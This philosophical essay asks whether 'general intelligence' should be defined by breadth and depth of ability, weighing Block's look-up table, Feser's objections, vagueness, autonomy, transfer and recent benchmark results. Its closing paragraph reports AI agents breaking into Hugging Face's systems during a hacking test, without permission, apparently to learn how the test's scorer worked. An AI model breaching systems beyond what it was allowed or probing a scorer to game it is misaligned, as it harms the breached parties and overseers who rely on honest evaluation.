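A general practitioner treats coughs, rashes, back pain and depression. She refers patients with brain tumours to surgeons and doesn't treat horses. People still call her a general practitioner, because the word "general" distinguishes her from cardiologists and dermatologists. If biologists discovered ten thousand new diseases of fish, she could treat a smaller share of all known diseases, but her practice would be just as general.

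A vet who treats cats, cows and parrots might call even a general practitioner a specialist in one species. The vet and the doctor's patients would agree about which diseases the doctor can treat, but the vet has a wider range of diseases in mind.

Computer scientists also use "general" relative to a range. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* describes ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer, because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions. It was general-purpose even though later computers far exceed its speed and memory.

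Similarly, humans are specialised relative to all computable tasks, but general compared with a calculator or a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues go too far when they say that human intelligence isn't general "in any meaningful way", since the comparison with a calculator is meaningful. They also describe humans as "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", which is very close to saying that humans have general intelligence, in the sense of competence across many kinds of task.

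The critics' examples of scrambled optic nerves and retinal photographs show that humans can't learn absolutely anything, but not that ordinary humans lack broad competence. To conclude that humans lack general intelligence, the critics have to use "general" in a stricter sense than that.

A survey could test whether the stricter sense is the usual one. Researchers could tell one group about tasks that no human could learn, tell another group nothing, and ask both whether a typical adult has general intelligence. If most people in the first group said no and most in the second said yes, that would suggest that people had been assuming unlimited learning, which would cast doubt on the premise.

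Discoveries about the mind could also count against the premise that humans are generally intelligent. If skills never transferred, someone who had learned to count sheep would have to learn again from scratch to count coins. People might still do many things, but they would lack general intelligence on Shevlin and colleagues' account, which requires applying the same mental resources to many tasks. Experts disagree about how far skills transfer, but people plainly don't have to relearn counting for each new kind of object.

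If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the choice of definition depends on what the concept is for. A neurologist describing what a patient has lost after a stroke needs a concept that applies to healthy adults, while engineers setting a distant target can use one that applies to no one. Goldfeder and colleagues fear that calling humans general encourages people to aim only at imitating them, a goal they consider far too limited. But one can call humans general and still want to build specialized systems that do what humans can't.

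Yampolskiy himself points out that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because surpassing humans in a few strategic domains is enough. This weakens the safety argument for a strict definition, which is that people who treat human abilities as the limit may underestimate what machines could do.

Someone who wants to compare all possible minds has good reason not to treat the human range as special. But a scale like Legg and Hutter's would suit that purpose better than a definition that no finite system can meet.

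## Whether what remains is too weak

Without the four demands, the account by Chen and colleagues requires only sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Ordinary humans have both, so the exclusion argument doesn't count against it. But a definition can also fail by including too much. "Has a pulse", for example, applies to all living humans but also to hamsters. To show that breadth and depth are not enough for general intelligence, a critic needs an example of something that has plenty of both but plainly isn't intelligent.

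### The look-up table

The best-known example is a machine from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which argues against defining intelligence by behaviour. By "intelligent" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else, so anything that fails his standard also lacks general intelligence.

Block first made the behavioural definition as strong as he could, because fooling a judge is too easy. A program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum played a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks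 that no judge would think of making.

Block's machine has this capacity. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

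The machine's replies are all sensible, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which lets him make brilliant moves even if he is bad at chess.

The same trick could also control a robot. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of finitely many black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each. Such a robot would appear to have as much breadth and depth as anyone could want.

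In his remarks at Daily Nous, Maudlin uses a look-up table of this sort to argue that the Nature comment's informal definition "fails immediately", because only the people who filled in the table would be intelligent.

Nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one atom per string, the table could cover conversations of only five sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Drew McDermott's still larger estimate of about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries for a table covering fifty exchanges.

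Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He is right, but then the table shows only that the definition is intensionally inadequate, meaning that it fails in some possible case. It doesn't show that the definition includes anything that actually exists and lacks intelligence.

One could try to exclude the table by requiring more of the behaviour, such as the ability to keep up a sensible conversation for any length of time, since the table's programmers have to stop somewhere. Block answers that people can't do this either. No human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, so passing one can't be necessary for intelligence. This is the exclusion argument, made 45 years before the Nature comment. He gives a similar answer to the proposal that an intelligent system must avoid methods that need exponentially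 more resources as the task gets longer. Human brains may well use such methods, and manage only because the tasks people face are short enough.

Others reject Block's verdict or the lesson he draws from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the machine does process information, however inefficiently, so someone could credit it with some intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If so, a more careful description of behaviour might be enough to exclude the machine.

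If Block is right about the table, whether it refutes Chen and colleagues depends on what they mean by a cognitive ability. They explain depth as "strong performance", which suggests that an ability is just a reliable way of getting the right output. The table has abilities in that sense, but not if having an ability means being able to work out the output.

The definition needs only a small repair, because Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think alike. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds work on quite different principles, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of process. We can therefore add that a generally intelligent system must do more than retrieve answers that others worked out for it. This condition excludes the table but not bus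 drivers or Martians, and it doesn't require similarity to humans. Block admits that he can't say much about what the table lacks, beyond a "richness" that may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

### Evidence from how a thing was made

Chen and colleagues could say that they infer intelligence from behaviour rather than define it as behaviour. They point out that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, but rely on evidence from conversation and problem-solving. This is an inference to the best explanation. When a stranger talks sensibly for an hour, we conclude that she is thinking, because nothing else explains it as well. A giant table would explain it, but none could fit in the universe.

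Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that any argument from the table's impossibility is incomplete, because physics may rule out the table without ruling out every other way of simulating intelligence.

Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but he thinks Chen and colleagues ignore relevant evidence. We start from our own case and attribute intelligence to others when we think they do something suitably similar. If we know that the speaker is human and has no phone to consult, we have a reason to trust what her behaviour suggests. He compares this to telling at a glance whether fruit in a shop is real, which is reliable in a grocer's, but not if many people have been making things that look like fruit.

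Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all wax apples look real at a glance. In a shop where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that looks real is almost certainly real. In a theatre workshop where 99 apples in 100 are wax, an apple that looks just as real has only about a 2% chance of being real.

So Chen and colleagues can't dismiss questions about how a system was made as bias. Maudlin would give a silicon-based alien more benefit of the doubt than a computer, because the alien presumably evolved and no team of engineers designed it. But he goes further and says language models *prove* that an unintelligent system with good outputs needn't be bigger than the universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

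Knowing how language models were made does suggest a rival explanation of their successes. They learned from human writing, so a model may give a good answer because someone had already written it down, much as Block's chess player repeats a grandmaster's move. One can check this case by case. A commenter at Leiter Reports quotes a paper from early 2026 about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Four results announced as new were already in the literature, and according to the paper, mathematicians had probably found the others too. The rival explanation is a serious one for those problems, but it is much weaker for a newly invented problem.

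In *Human mind and LLMs only one is a black box*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, establishing that a machine had general intelligence would require stronger evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

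A complete account of a mechanism doesn't usually rule out an account in terms of thought. If neuroscientists could one day trace every nerve signal behind a bus driver's decision to take another route, they would have explained how she thought of it. By Vannacci's standard, however, we would then have lost our grounds for calling her intelligent, which means we can call her intelligent now only because we don't fully understand her brain.

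### Feser's objections

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that the definition is circular, because a "cognitive" task is ordinarily one that takes intelligence. General intelligence would then be the ability to do many things that take intelligence.

That would be a bad fault in a definition of intelligence, but Chen and colleagues are defining *general* intelligence. Defining a general store as a shop that sells many kinds of goods doesn't require explaining what a shop is. But if they use this defence, their definition only separates general intelligence from narrow intelligence, and can't establish that a particular machine has any intelligence at all.

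Feser also thinks the definition is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellowish metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite, even if he has. Similarly, Feser argues, breadth and depth don't distinguish intelligence from mimicry. He notes that Chen and colleagues call calculators and chess programs "narrow" intelligences, although many critics think such machines only mimic intelligence. But a definition is too broad only if it covers something it shouldn't. The miner's critics can show him a lump of pyrite, and Feser needs a similar example of something that has breadth and depth but only mimics intelligence. Block's machine is one, but it is imaginary. A language model can't serve as the example, because Feser disagrees with Chen and colleagues about whether it only mimics intelligence.

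Feser's remaining objection is that Chen and colleagues list the effects of intelligence and leave out its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its molecules, but those features aren't its essence, since heavy water shares them and has a different composition. Likewise, he thinks, skill in mathematics, language and science results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence is. He thinks its essence is three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

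Ordinary humans have these capacities. A bus driver has the concept of a diversion, believes that there will be one if the bridge is closed, learns that the bridge is closed, and concludes that passengers for the hospital should get off early. The exclusion argument therefore gives no reason to drop Feser's condition. Block's machine presumably fails the condition, which is the correct result.

Feser adds that skill in mathematics and language follows from intelligence rather than being part of its essence, so immaturity or brain damage can block it. A reader replies under the post that circumstances can also prevent someone from reasoning, so the distinction between essence and effects doesn't explain what can be blocked. The reader is right, but this doesn't affect Feser's main point, which is that people can do mathematics because they can form concepts and reason, just as water is clear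 because of its molecules.

Even if that is so, a definition by effects can pick out the right things. People identified water reliably long before anyone knew about molecules. To decide whether a stranger has concepts, we still have to go by what she says and does, which is the evidence Chen and colleagues use.

Feser thinks we don't need such evidence about computers. However good Penn and Teller's tricks get, we know they aren't magic, because we know the performers use sleight of hand. Similarly, he argues, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so nothing they produce can be more than a simulation. He regards this as a simple conceptual point, so he sees no need to ask which explanation is best.

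The comparison works only if meaning can't come from a process that responds to physical properties. Nerve cells also respond to voltages and chemicals, not to meanings, yet people understand what they read. Feser could answer that human understanding isn't a wholly physical process. Many philosophers disagree, and that question is much more complicated than whether a magic trick uses a trapdoor.

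### Whether vagueness is an excuse

Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. Critics may suspect that a definition without a threshold can't be wrong and is therefore uninformative. Feser complains that they never say how much something can differ from human intelligence and still be intelligent. He says that someone who claimed a stone was intelligent couldn't defend the claim by adding that intelligence needn't resemble ours.

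Vague words can still be useful. Biologists can study life without settling whether a virus is alive. Doctors can tell that someone recovering from pneumonia was ill last week, even though it is unclear exactly when she becomes healthy again.

A definition of a vague term can still be wrong about clear cases. Block points out that if someone's definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one, and replying that "life" is vague wouldn't help. If breadth and depth consist only of outputs, the programmers of Block's look-up table machine could give it as much of both as they chose, so it would pass every threshold and wouldn't be a borderline case. Chen and colleagues therefore can't answer the look-up table objection by saying that general intelligence is vague.

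Vagueness also makes it harder to show that a particular system qualifies. Suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive task, and the threshold for general intelligence could reasonably be anywhere from 60 to 80. A system that can do 95 qualifies under any of these thresholds, and one that can do 20 qualifies under none. If a system can do 70, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice, and neither side can accuse the other of a mistake. Someone who says that a machine clearly has general intelligence has to show that it can do more than 80.

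That would be fairly easy to check if there were only one scale, but *Turing cycles* suggests that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Similarly, a man with excellent eyesight and a failing heart is healthy in one respect and not in another. We can still call him unhealthy overall, because his heart matters more to his life than his eyesight. Chen and colleagues need a similar view about which gaps matter most, and counting domains doesn't provide one.

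### Demands that ordinary humans meet

Some critics think general intelligence requires learning from few examples, having a lasting memory, forming one's own goals, or transferring knowledge to new situations. Ordinary humans can do all of these, so the exclusion argument can't rule out any of the requirements. One can instead ask whether something could have enough breadth and depth without meeting them.

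Chen and colleagues argue against requiring quick learning, giving the example of a chess master who took ten years to become as good as a rival who took one. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a language model needs. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the baby recognizes patterns, whereas the model relies on the quantity of data. David Duffy replies in the same discussion that a difference in the amount of data doesn't show that the two kinds of learning can't be compared.

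The chess master shows that someone can learn slowly and still become highly skilled, but many ordinary tasks consist of learning something quickly. A new waiter has to learn the table numbers in an evening, and a guest at a party learns a card game from one explanation and a practice round. Someone who needed ten years for each of these would lack a large part of what people do with their minds. So a system needs some quick learning to have breadth, however slowly it learned in the past. One commenter at Leiter Reports says there are many good examples of language models picking up new patterns from the text they are given, an ability that the amount of their training data doesn't measure.

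A definition can also require enough memory to finish most ordinary tasks, perhaps with notes. A system that forgot each sentence before the next one couldn't hold a conversation. But a definition probably can't require new memories that last for years, because people with the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome may still have general intelligence. A diary can help them keep an appointment.

The requirement to have goals of one's own has caused more argument. Chen and colleagues grant that present language models don't form independent goals as humans do, but deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They add that we shouldn't treat intelligence and autonomy as the same thing just because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

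Will Conner finds this hasty. He proposes that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer its knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue those goals adaptively. He claims only that general intelligence requires autonomy, not that autonomy is identical to intelligence or a component of it. Remarks about responsibility don't address that claim. If a student had given the oracle as an answer, he would have asked for much more argument.

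A commenter at Leiter Reports gives a reason for Conner's requirement. In a truly new situation, nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to work out what is worth doing. If it can't, it only offers possible responses, and the user supplies the intelligence to choose among them. The commenter adds that the oracle is a poor example, because people believed that a god with his own purposes spoke through it.

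The oracle could tell you how to put out a kitchen fire if you asked, but a bus driver at home would smell the smoke and go to look without being asked. Noticing that something needs doing is a cognitive task, and an oracle that waits for questions can't do it. Whether this is enough to deny the oracle general intelligence depends on how much of human thinking consists of such tasks.

Requiring sub-goals is also different from requiring final goals. If someone asks an assistant to arrange a conference, she has to decide for herself to compare venues, ring the caterers and find a replacement for a speaker who has flu. She couldn't do the job without sub-goals, so breadth requires them. Another commenter at Leiter Reports says that some language models already set themselves sub-goals and return to them after reaching a dead end. But the assistant doesn't need to have wanted a conference herself.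 Neurologists describe patients who, after certain brain injuries, hardly ever begin anything unprompted but can answer questions and solve problems when asked. It would be odd to say that these patients had lost their general intelligence, though they presumably once had goals of their own. The case for requiring final goals of one's own is therefore much weaker than the case for requiring sub-goals.

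Transfer most deserves a place in the definition, and Shevlin and colleagues' account already requires it. A thousand separate programs that each do one job have many skills between them, but nothing one program learns helps another.

But if the definition requires transfer, it has to cover how a system gets its answers as well as what they are. Block's machine would answer a riddle the judge had just made up, so from outside it would seem to cope with something new. In fact the riddle and its answer were already on its list, and the machine applied nothing it had learned from other riddles. Requiring transfer in this sense excludes the look-up table and gives some content to the "richness" that Block found hard to describe. It excludes no ordinary human, since everyone applies some of what they learn to new cases.

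### Whether "AGI" has lost its original meaning

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that the idea of AGI included requirements like these from the start: robustness across environments, reliable generalization to new problems, and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. In their view, recent writers have replaced them with good results on standard tests or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

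Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper as a widely used formal statement of the original idea. It supports them on breadth but less on their other points. The environment supplies the rewards, so the agent doesn't have to choose its own goals. The measure has no pass mark, so it can't be used to show that a system falls short. An agent's score depends entirely on how much reward its actions earn, which makes this one of the behaviour-based definitions they criticize. A large enough look-up table would score very well on it.

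They also cite Ben Goertzel. The book for which Legg suggested the term "AGI" does support them, because its description required autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to handle problems unknown to the system's makers. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 description mentions neither. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition, on which GPT-5 scored 57%. That score supports the view that the systems of 2025 fell short, but the definition is a battery of tests, which fits badly with the complaint that recent writers rely on them.

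Chen and colleagues therefore had no single original standard to weaken, although several early descriptions did require more than good test results. A uniform early usage would mean that writers who use "AGI" more leniently should warn their readers, but it wouldn't settle what general intelligence is.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case about evidence. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Similarly, a model can do well on a medical test and still become unreliable when the questions change slightly. Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. But a firm's earnings depend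 on prices, habits and management as well as on how intelligent its workers or machines are.

They also claimed in 2026, in answer to the February comment, that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning and depend heavily on human scaffolding. Parts of this quickly became outdated. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

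The claim about scaffolding has held up better. Astra's score on the same games rose to 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main goal seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked. They pursued this sub-goal together without permission, but it arose from a task people had set them.
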